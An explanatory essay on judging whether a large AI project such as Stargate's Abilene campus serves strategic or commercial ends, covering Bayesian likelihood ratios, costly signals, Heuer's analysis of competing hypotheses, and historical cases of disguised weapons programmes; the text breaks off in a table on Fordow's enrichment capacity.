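# How to tell whether an AI project serves strategic or commercial ends: the observable indicators

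## What has to be told apart, and why AI makes it hard

A foreign intelligence service can often see that a large AI project exists without knowing what it is for. The project may have strategic intent (the aim of gaining military, intelligence or lasting geopolitical advantage for a state) or commercial intent (the aim of earning revenue or investment returns from AI products and services). Analysts can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely under one intent than the other. They did the same with missiles, reactors and satellites during the Cold War, with mixed success, and intent is in several ways harder to judge with AI.

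### One campus, two stories

The data centre campus at Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in that research group's directory of data centres, gives November 2026 estimates of 824 megawatts of power for the computing equipment, computing capacity equal to 1.02 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle, a cloud company, owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

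Such a site supplies compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Outsiders usually measure it in chips or megawatts of electricity. Training means fitting a model's internal numbers to very large amounts of data, and inference means running the trained model for users. Frontier models are the most advanced models of the day, and training one takes an exceptional amount of compute.

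Abilene makes good sense as a cloud business. Oracle builds capacity, a customer pays for it, and investors put up the money. On 20 November 2026, Oracle said that stock and bond offerings and vendor financing fully covered its contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out of a planned expansion of the site, as tenants sometimes do.

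Stargate also makes sense as a state bid for AI dominance. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised that the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and President Trump both presented the plan as a national imperative in the contest with China. That June, OpenAI (2025) repeated the phrase about strategic capability and contrasted the project with China's "autocratic version of AI". These statements are weak evidence of strategic intent, because a company that wants land, power and subsidies from American governments has every reason to talk this way whatever its plans are. An analyst in Beijing could still build a whole case for strategic intent from OpenAI's own publications.

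### Existence and purpose

Whether a project exists and what it is for are separate questions that call for different evidence. For very large sites, the first question is nearly solved. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how free, low-resolution satellite images of Abilene show roughly when contractors cleared the land and finished the roofs. Sharper images show the cooling units, and Epoch AI uses their number and type to estimate how much power the computers draw.

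Smaller AI data centres are harder to identify. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, and that these account for about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Most of that compute is therefore outside these sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the size of the electrical load doesn't distinguish a data centre below about ten megawatts from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and the owner of a site of any size can generate power off the grid.

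Finding a site does little to establish its purpose. A senior American official said in a 1967 memo, quoted in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), that a state could often locate another's nuclear facilities from outside, but that "what goes on in those facilities" was usually impossible to determine without inspection. AI presents the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has always relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm before it happens. Data centres can be physically measured, as Abilene shows, but the measurements give their size, and a site of 824 megawatts could serve either strategic or commercial ends.

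### Three meanings of "strategic"

Analysts conflate several claims under the word "strategic". One is that the armed forces or intelligence agencies will use the product. Another is that a state directs the project by setting its goals, funding it, or having the power to give it orders. The most ambitious is that the project aims for a lasting lead through superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that a state that alone possessed it could gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals.

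Any of these can hold without the others. A company can sell an ordinary commercial system to a defence ministry without being directed by the state. A government might also direct a project with no military purpose, such as a national computing cluster that it pays for and gives to hospitals and universities.

The bid for a lasting lead is the hardest to classify, because companies as well as states seem to be making it. Its textbook form is a state programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a proposal for one from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In their account, the government would channel AI chips into a desert compound full of top researchers. But they also write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. In its Stargate announcement,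 OpenAI says it is building towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

A company that wants to build superintelligence because it would be the most profitable product in history has commercial intent, but that may not reassure a rival government. If the company succeeds, its home state could take over the result or benefit from having it on its soil. An analyst can therefore be right that a project is commercial even though the project is exactly what the rival government fears. A report that calls a project "strategic" is of little use to decision-makers unless it says whether it means the developer's intent or the project's possible consequences.

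One project can also serve both ends. OpenAI invites partner countries to invest in expanding Stargate abroad "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". The same investment buys a share in a business and supports a geopolitical lead. Judging such a project means asking how much of the work serves each aim, and whether the strategic part would go ahead if the commercial part lost money.

### Distinguishability and integration

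Arms control scholars have studied this problem for other technologies. Vaynman and Volpe note that almost all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so calling a technology dual-use explains very little. Two differences between technologies matter more. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical differences between the two versions, whether they are developed separately, whether their owners deploy them in visibly different ways, and how long conversion takes. The second, integration, is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and the military, and it is high for cheap technologies with many uses.

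Space launchers and long-range missiles were hard to tell apart at first but later became easy to distinguish. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space facilities, but the space programme and the missile force shared boosters and launch sites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect both space and missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. After that, space launchers grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while intercontinental missiles were moved into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections.

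Other scholars credit better reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the judgement in the 1971 intelligence estimate rests on differences between the boosters and launch sites themselves. The 1962 evidence supports their reply, since the Americans could already see the sites then but could not tell them apart.

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 ended without a ban. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. Space systems had also spread into precision strike, surveillance, shipping and surveying, so an inspector looking for one weapon would have learned about much else.

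Low distinguishability and high integration together make verification difficult. When civilian and military uses look alike, outsiders need close access to tell them apart, but if the technology is also used throughout a country's economy and forces, that access could expose much else, so the owner has good reason to refuse it. Nuclear power has low distinguishability without high integration. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so states have accepted international inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the five technologies they place there, only biological weapons have ever had a treaty, and that treaty has no verification protocol.

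They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies their framework, similarly concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. This forecast comes from the theory rather than from their data, which cover 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. The data deliberately exclude technologies that only enable other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is more like these than like a missile.

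*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls civilian and military AI research completely inseparable, "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". But those different contexts may still help observers tell the two apart. Missile silos, for example, are a deployment context, and they revealed the Soviet missile force.

### Where the ambiguity sits in a foundation model

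*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on broad data and then adapt them to particular tasks. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, accepts that the models are highly integrated and generally hard to tell apart by use, but he argues that the difficulty changes over a model's life and examines it at four points.

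The inputs are data, algorithms and compute. Chips that run climate models can also run simulations for war planning. Hickey considers the inputs the hardest stage to interpret, though compute is somewhat more promising than the other two. They are also the least threatening stage, because a warehouse of chips is only potential capacity.

A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could sift intelligence reports. The more general a model becomes, the less sense it makes to sort its capabilities into civilian and military. Secrecy makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, since companies often test civilian uses openly while armed forces test theirs covertly.

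Use cases are the tasks that people give the model within a larger system of hardware and software. Purpose is easier to identify here because military hardware is specialised. Hickey's example is Aegis, a US missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but is poor at anything else. The United States could signal which threat it had in mind by choosing where to deploy it. A general model fitted to the same job might also work against longer-range missiles, which would make the signal less clear, although the interceptors would still have physical limits.

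For deployment, Hickey asks how much the civilian and military versions differ, and how much progress in one spills over to the other. He expresses the spillover as the ratio *y*/*x*, where a civilian improvement of *x* percent causes a military improvement of *y* percent. A ratio close to 1 means that the two sectors advance together and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart. In 2024 he judged the ratio low because armed forces had barely adopted foundation models. That judgement is now dated, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes strategic adversaries racing to embed AI agents in their militaries.

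Hickey places AI near the hard end because switching a general model from one use to another takes relatively few resources. Developers spend most of their compute and data on the first phase of training, which gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning, which then fits the model to a particular job, needs far less of both. A state could therefore carry out the first phase openly, as a civilian project, and later fine-tune the model for military use in secret. The Soviet Union could not have turned a space launch centre into a field of missile silos so easily or so secretly.

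Before an army can switch a model to military use, it still has to test the model, connect it to its own equipment and make it reliable enough to trust. Hickey argues that this work helps outside observers, but it is needed only when a project ends in a military system. A bid for a lasting lead through superintelligence may never reach that point, and most of it would take place among the inputs and capabilities, where outsiders see least.

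### What depends on the answer

The judgement matters most to governments that are considering sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The measures escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. *AI Sovereignty* also describes it as plausible that states will target the data centres that train and serve military AI, and mentions the lists of airfields and missile silos that both sides kept in the Cold War.

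Under MAIM, states therefore have to separate destabilising projects from data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, though analysts dispute whether rivals can observe enough for the scheme to work. A government that mistakes a commercial site for a strategic one may attack a business and start a needless conflict, while one that makes the opposite mistake may let a rival take a lead that it cannot recover. Abilene would be hard to classify even with good information, because OpenAI said at the outset that it wanted the new compute both "to train leading models" and to deliver products.

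## How to rate an indicator

Abilene's size fits both of the stories that people tell about it, so an analyst needs a way to say how far a given fact favours one story over the other. Four questions do most of that work:

- Can outsiders observe the indicator, and by what means?
- What is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable is it if the project is strategic than if it is commercial?
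- What would spoofing cost, that is, arranging what outsiders see so that they misjudge the project's purpose?
- Would the spoofer gain by hiding strategic work or by exaggerating it?

It is best to answer these questions for each kind of indicator before looking at a particular project, because once the owner is under suspicion, almost any fact seems to confirm it.

### What outsiders can observe

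Satellite images show how big a site is, as at Abilene. Open sources such as planning files, company accounts, job advertisements and research papers show what the owner is willing to publish, and sometimes more. Intercepted communications can reveal who gives the orders, and human sources can report what managers think the project is for. The most direct evidence of purpose can also be falsified by a single liar. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) mentions the informant code-named Curveball, whose invented account of Iraqi biological weapons helped motivate the 2003 invasion.

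An analyst who finds nothing has to ask why. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, lists four possible reasons in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The expected event may not have happened, it may be impossible to observe, the other side may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. "No public product" therefore always means "we found no public product", which affects how much weight the finding deserves.

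### What the observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that an indicator justifies. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the indicator = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the project is strategic divided by the probability that it is commercial. The odds before you observe the indicator come from the base rate, the share of comparable projects that are strategic.

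Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of comparable projects are strategic, so the odds that a project is strategic are 1 to 49 before considering the indicator. Suppose also that 60% of strategic projects and 10% of commercial ones have no public product. The lack of a public product then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 49 and the probability that the project is strategic to 6/55, or about 11%.

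Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI projects are strategic, and 12 of those have no product. Of the 980 commercial projects, 98 have no product either. Finding that a project has no product therefore raises the probability that it is strategic from 2% to about 11%, but the project is still about eight times as likely to be commercial. If 20% of projects were strategic, and the share without a product in each group stayed the same, the probability would be 60%. Two analysts who agree about the indicator can therefore still disagree badly about the project if they assume different base rates.

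Suppose that the people running strategic projects learn that a missing product attracts attention. Most of them create a product as cover, so only 15% of strategic projects still show the indicator. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to about 3%.

The fronts also weaken the opposite finding, that a project does have a public product. Before the fronts existed, 40% of strategic projects and 90% of commercial ones had a product, a ratio of 0.44, so seeing one more than halved the probability that a project was strategic. Afterwards the shares are 85% and 90%, a ratio of about 0.94, so seeing a product barely lowers that probability.

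| | No public product | Public product |
|---|---|---|
| Few fronts | ratio 6, probability 10.9% | ratio 0.44, probability 0.9% |
| Many fronts | ratio 1.5, probability 3.0% | ratio 0.94, probability 1.9% |

An analyst who kept using the old ratios would therefore be too alarmed by projects without products and too reassured by projects with them. If five out of six of the strategic projects that would otherwise have lacked a product released one as a front, the ratio would be 1 and the indicator would be useless.

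Poor searching weakens the indicator even if nobody is lying. Suppose, using the earlier figures without fronts, that analysts overlook a fifth of existing products, perhaps because the owners sell them in a market the analysts don't follow. They will then report "no product" for 68% of strategic projects and 28% of commercial ones. The ratio drops from 6 to about 2.4, and the probability from 11% to about 5%.

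### Signals, indices and what a lie costs

Some indicators are much easier to fake than others. The political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory on this difference in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguishes signals, which are statements or acts that a deceiver can produce as easily as an honest actor can, from indices, which are facts that observers believe to be tied to the truth. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, describes indices as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to fake easily.

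OpenAI's promise of "a strategic capability" for the United States is a signal. A hardened missile silo was closer to an index, because the Soviet Union needed its silos to protect its missiles and could not give them up for the sake of appearances. AI projects have indices too, but the obvious ones, chips and electricity, show only how large a project is. It is much harder to name something that a strategic project must have and a commercial one would not.

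The theory of costly signals explains how an actor can make a claim about its intentions believable. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory to AI. According to the study, policymakers can make a pledge credible by exposing themselves to political, reputational or financial losses if they break it. Other costly signals involve spending money up front.

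A signal of commercial intent completely separates commercial projects from strategic ones only if a strategic project would lose more by sending it than it would gain by being believed, while a commercial project would lose less than it would gain. A high price alone is not enough. The campus at Abilene, for example, is expensive but fails this test because its buildings and chips cost the same whatever they are for. Renting most of the chips to outside customers is a better signal, because a commercial owner earns money from it, while a strategic owner loses computing time it needs for its own work.

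If the imitation is worthwhile for only some strategic projects, the signal is still partly informative. The ratio moves closer to 1 but doesn't reach it, as in the product fronts example.

This is harder in AI than in most industries because a spoofer may expect to gain so much. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a lasting lead over its rivals might consider a few billion dollars a reasonable price for a convincing front. Analysts should therefore compare what spoofing an indicator would require with what the suspected spoofer hopes to gain. The most useful indicators are those that a project can't spoof without slowing its strategic work, because a larger budget may not make up for lost time.

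An indicator's weight also depends on who is sending the signal. CSET points out that private companies lead much of AI innovation and their motives may diverge from those of their home state. A company can sincerely commit, at great expense, to serving only civilian customers, but that commitment doesn't bind a government that could later requisition its chips.

### Which way the deception runs

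Most people who discuss spoofing assume that its purpose is to hide strategic work. An actor has a clear motive to hide such work if rivals might respond with sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager describes a similar incentive in diplomacy, where a state that is resolved to act may imitate an unresolved one to catch the other side unprepared. Where this incentive exists, calm behaviour is weak evidence of harmless intentions.

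Others gain by exaggerating. OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate when it announced Stargate, and a government that is behind in AI may want rivals to think it is ahead. Hiding lowers the share of strategic projects that show an indicator, while exaggeration raises the share of commercial projects that show it. Both push the ratio towards 1, but they affect different indicators. The people running a disguised strategic project would rather conceal any intelligence officers on its staff, while those running a commercial project may be glad to give patriotic speeches.

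An indicator deserves more weight if the project's owner would not have wanted it to come out. For example, evidence of military customers counts for more when it comes from a company courting foreign buyers than from one courting the defence ministry.

A statement can still be informative even if making it takes no resources. In Trager's model, a threat can damage relations well beyond the issue at hand, so a state that is not serious has a reason not to make one. By the same logic, a government that openly declared a bid for AI dominance would give its rivals a reason to act, so analysts should take the declaration more seriously than a phrase in a company's announcement.

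### Why an index wears out

An index is useful because the party being watched has no reason to control it, or isn't able to. Once that party learns what analysts are looking at, it has a reason to interfere. Deceivers manipulate indices as well as signals, and they will probably start with whatever is easiest to change. They can take down a job advertisement in an afternoon, but not the power supply of a large training site. Every likelihood ratio therefore depends on an assumption about what the other side knows, and it should be dated because that knowledge can change.

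A government that threatens to sabotage strategic projects probably has to publish some of its indicators, even though keeping them secret would help preserve their value. Its rivals need some idea of what would provoke it, or the threat will not deter them. Honest companies also need to know which facts cause alarm, or they can't reassure anyone. The government should expect the published indicators to lose value first.

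### Heuer's matrix

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known procedure for rating evidence about intentions. Heuer designed it because analysts often pick the explanation that seems most likely, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and fail to notice that the same evidence fits the alternatives.

ACH has eight steps. Analysts first list every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group whose members think differently. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and the things they expected to see but did not. Next they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge, row by row, how well each item fits each hypothesis. They remove the items that fit every hypothesis. They then try to disprove the remaining hypotheses and favor the one with the least evidence against it. They check how far the result depends on a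 few critical items, report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and name future events that would show they were wrong.

In the row-by-row comparison, Heuer makes his most important point, that evidence consistent with every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them. He compares it to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. A vast new data centre is evidence of this kind. It shows that somebody is serious about AI, but an analyst could collect fifty more facts like it without learning whether the project's purpose is strategic or commercial.

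Heuer also allows analysts to put numbers in the matrix. Each cell then holds the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and the ratio of the "strategic" and "commercial" probabilities is the likelihood ratio. He suggests a further scale for how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence, and how much reason they would have to do it.

For AI projects, the list of hypotheses should include a strategic project behind a commercial front and a commercial project presented as strategic. Heuer warns against dropping deception from the list merely because nobody has found signs of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few. He would keep the hypothesis until the evidence disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found nothing. This advice is sound, but a suspicious analyst can abuse it by starting to treat the lack of evidence as a sign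 of the deceiver's skill. By Bayes' rule, if deception makes visible traces more likely at all, a thorough search that finds none should lower the probability of deception, though perhaps only a little.

### What tests of the method found

Intelligence agencies have taught ACH widely, but experiments give little reason to think that it improves judgement overall. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) asked fifty intelligence analysts to work out which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given twelve facts about him. Half had to use ACH. All of them knew how large each tribe was and how common each trait was within it, which are the numbers that Bayes' rule requires.

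Karvetski and Mandel report that the group using ACH was no more accurate than the control group and was less likely to use the base rates. Its probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, against 154% in the control group, though chance could explain that gap. ACH users were much better at rating how useful each fact was, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the control group.

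Ignoring base rates is a serious mistake when strategic projects are rare. Dhami and colleagues note that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gives no guidance on prior probabilities and departs from Bayes' rule when base rates are far from even. In the example with a 2% base rate, a missing product counts against the commercial hypothesis but not the strategic one. An analyst who tallied the evidence against each hypothesis would therefore rank "strategic" first, although "commercial" is eight times more likely.

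Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with evidence closer to what analysts get, which came from informants of varying reliability and used words like "likely" instead of percentages. They gave six fictional criminal cases to 227 Canadian graduates. The ACH group did no better than the other group on any test of consistency, and both groups changed their minds less than their own assessments of the evidence warranted. ACH users also tended to treat evenly balanced evidence as favouring one side, which is the mistake Heuer wanted to prevent. However, the participants were not professional analysts, and the study measured the consistency of their judgements, not their accuracy.

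*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and finds that the technique (ACH) has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. It advises agencies not to make ACH compulsory. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, contributed to much of this research, so a test by other researchers is useful. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to assess a witness's credibility as if one side or the court had hired them. ACH did not significantly affect their ratings or which evidence they stressed. The comparison group was already following German standards that require experts to test alternative hypotheses, so the result is mainly evidence against the extra structure of the ACH matrix.

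Most of these experiments were small, and none involved a state that was deceiving analysts over several years. They still support keeping the written record and Heuer's questions about each item of evidence, but replacing the tally of evidence against each hypothesis with Bayes' rule.

### Making the numbers accountable

No dataset of AI projects with known intent exists, so the base rate and likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs are all judgements. Forecasters of wars and coups have an easier task, because those events eventually become public. Even so, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found the data for such forecasts scarce and inconsistent, and concluded that individuals' intentions are hard to deduce even with high-quality classified intelligence.

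Strategic projects that have been exposed were probably worse disguised than those that have not, so a ratio calculated from the exposed cases will make the indicators look better than they are.

Analysts also favour some kinds of evidence over others. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence services will find different indicators credible because of individual biases and organisational interests and practices. An agency that has spent years counting chips and megawatts may overestimate how much they reveal about a project's purpose.

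Giving ranges makes such judgements easier to challenge. An analyst might estimate that 40 to 80% of strategic projects have no public product, compared with 5 to 20% of commercial ones. The ratio between these shares could then be anywhere from 2 to 16. With a base rate of 2%, the probability that a project without a public product is strategic runs from about 4% to about 25%. If the range for a ratio includes 1, the analyst does not know which way the indicator points and should say so.

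As a further safeguard, the analyst should record which projects they counted as comparable, how they estimated each of the two shares, what they assumed the other side knew, and when they made the judgement. A colleague can then dispute the 10% for commercial projects without disputing the whole assessment. Working in counts, as with the 1,000 projects above, also seems to help. In an experiment described by Karvetski and Mandel, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that break a population into counts, 83% did.

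The last practice is to score the judgements later. A project's intent may stay unknown for decades, so analysts need to attach predictions that events will settle sooner, such as a 70% chance that the project will have paying customers within a year. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the customers appear and 0.49 if they don't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so an analyst whose average is higher than that is adding nothing. A good record shows that an analyst understands how AI projects behave, but it is only indirect evidence that the analyst can tell what the projects are for, because a well-run front would have paying customers too.

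## How disguised weapons programmes were found out

Analysts have no collection of AI projects whose intent is known, but they can learn from weapons programmes that governments hid and outsiders later uncovered. One was discovered through a gap in the physics journals, another through a defector, a third through import records and a fourth through a count of centrifuges. These cases suggest which indicators have worked, but they are a much less reliable guide to how often.

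### The missing physics papers

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists around Leo Szilard tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that powers an atomic bomb. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of its bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed, but France's foremost nuclear physicist, Frédéric Joliot, refused. The papers eventually stopped. According to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of a Leningrad physics institute, they disappeared in the middle of 1940. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), the last reports appeared in the autumn of 1941.

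Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist from the Leningrad institute who was serving in the Soviet air force, noticed the gap and concluded that the Americans, the British and the Germans were all working on a bomb. He sent Igor Kurchatov, the leading Soviet nuclear physicist, pages of calculations and a sketch of a weapon. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, in April 1942 according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books.

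Shamberg finds that Georgy Flyorov's letter to Stalin did not play a decisive role in starting the Soviet bomb programme, and National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes it as unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives the popular account, in which Stalin responded by promptly setting up a programme. Soviet spies had already learned of British work on a bomb before the letter. An agent in London reported in September 1941 that a British committee expected a bomb to be possible within two years, and by October, Dyakov and Gurevich write, Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the committee's two reports.

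Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to draw scarce resources away from the war. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, also feared that the British had planted the material. The Soviet leadership formally established its atomic project in February 1943, seventeen months after the message from London.

Leonid Kvasnikov, who directed Soviet scientific intelligence, had noticed the same gap in published papers as Flyorov. This prompted him to ask Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on.

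The silence was weaker evidence of a bomb than the story suggests, though. Soviet work on fission had stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, because the physicists joined the army or moved to urgent war work. Kurchatov, for example, was protecting ships from magnetic mines. Two of his colleagues had sent the second half of a survey of fission research to a journal in 1941, but it was not published until 1983. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have suspected a bomb project that did not yet exist. Flyorov was also only partly right about Germany. It had an atomic project, but when he and other Soviet scientists went there to study it in 1945, they found it had not advanced very far.

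### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. The treaty gave outsiders no way to check compliance. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators had deleted on-site inspection from the original British draft.

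Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with a pharmaceutical cover. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) describes a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial body, that employed several thousand scientists and technicians. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union did need modern biotechnology. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret government edict in 1971 that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and another edict in 1974 that promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

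It was also hard to catch the programme's production plants making biological agents, because at least seven or eight of them would be ordered to do so only if a major war seemed likely. Planners called this mobilisation capacity. Together, these plants could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of the order. Until then, their purpose was almost the only thing to conceal.

Western governments had reason to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme well before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued for years about whether to believe them.

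The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989 (in October by most accounts, though Zilinskas gives March). He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. British and American officials questioned him at length, and in March 1990, some eighteen years after the expansion began, their governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Pasechnik's name and story did not appear in a newspaper until 1994, according to an earlier article by Zilinskas.

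Soviet leaders kept denying the programme, although Western leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he denied it to presidents and prime ministers. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev's own military officials also habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin, his successor in the Kremlin, admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure.

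Pasechnik and the defectors who followed him could describe what the laboratories did, but could say much less about why the leadership wanted the weapons. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and the documents from the time are still secret. Leitenberg, who wrote a long history of the programme with Zilinskas, was still asking in 2014 what the Soviet leaders had intended to use the weapons for, and against whom. The same limit is likely to apply to AI projects, since a defecting engineer may know exactly what a model can do without knowing what the government plans to do with it.

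### Al Hakam and the growth medium

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. That year its inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that the Iraqis said made protein for animal feed. The inspectors had doubts, but they found no weapons there, and the plant's fermenters were not proof either way, because fermenters that grow microbes for feed can also grow anthrax.

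Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, exposed its biological weapons programme. Hospitals use small amounts of the medium to diagnose infections. UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, one year's imports would have lasted the hospitals about two centuries, but growth medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, although hospital laboratories need small packs because the medium spoils soon after opening.

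Iraq said that the size of the order was a mistake and that rioters had destroyed some of the missing medium in 1991. UNSCOM reported the discrepancy to the Security Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, mainly at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996, nearly five years after their first visit.

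The growth medium imports were about as strong as indicators get. An honest health ministry might over-order by a factor of two or three, but hardly by two hundred, so the likelihood ratio was very high. Iraq also could not easily falsify the evidence afterwards, because the foreign suppliers had their own records. But the imports showed only that the hospital story was false. It took further inspections and Iraq's own admissions to link the medium to Al Hakam, and Al Hakam to weapons. Similar reasoning, that Iraq must be hiding weapons because it could not account for certain quantities of material, helped produce the mistaken case for war in 2003.

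### Fordow

In September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that they had already known about it. Their intelligence services had been watching the site, a tunnel complex at Fordow near the city of Qom, for several years.

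Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so Iran's Fordow plant could technically have made reactor fuel, as Iran said it would. But Iran had designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, and President Obama argued that its size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

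Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. One of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did at most about one unit a year, so the Fordow plant, with 3,000 of them, could have done at most about 3,000. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have taken more than thirty years to produce one year's fuel. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, or some twenty months' work at Fordow. Starting from uranium that another plant had already enriched to reactor level, Fordow would have needed about half a year.

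| Task | Work needed | Time at Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a large reactor | about 100,000 units | more than 30 years |
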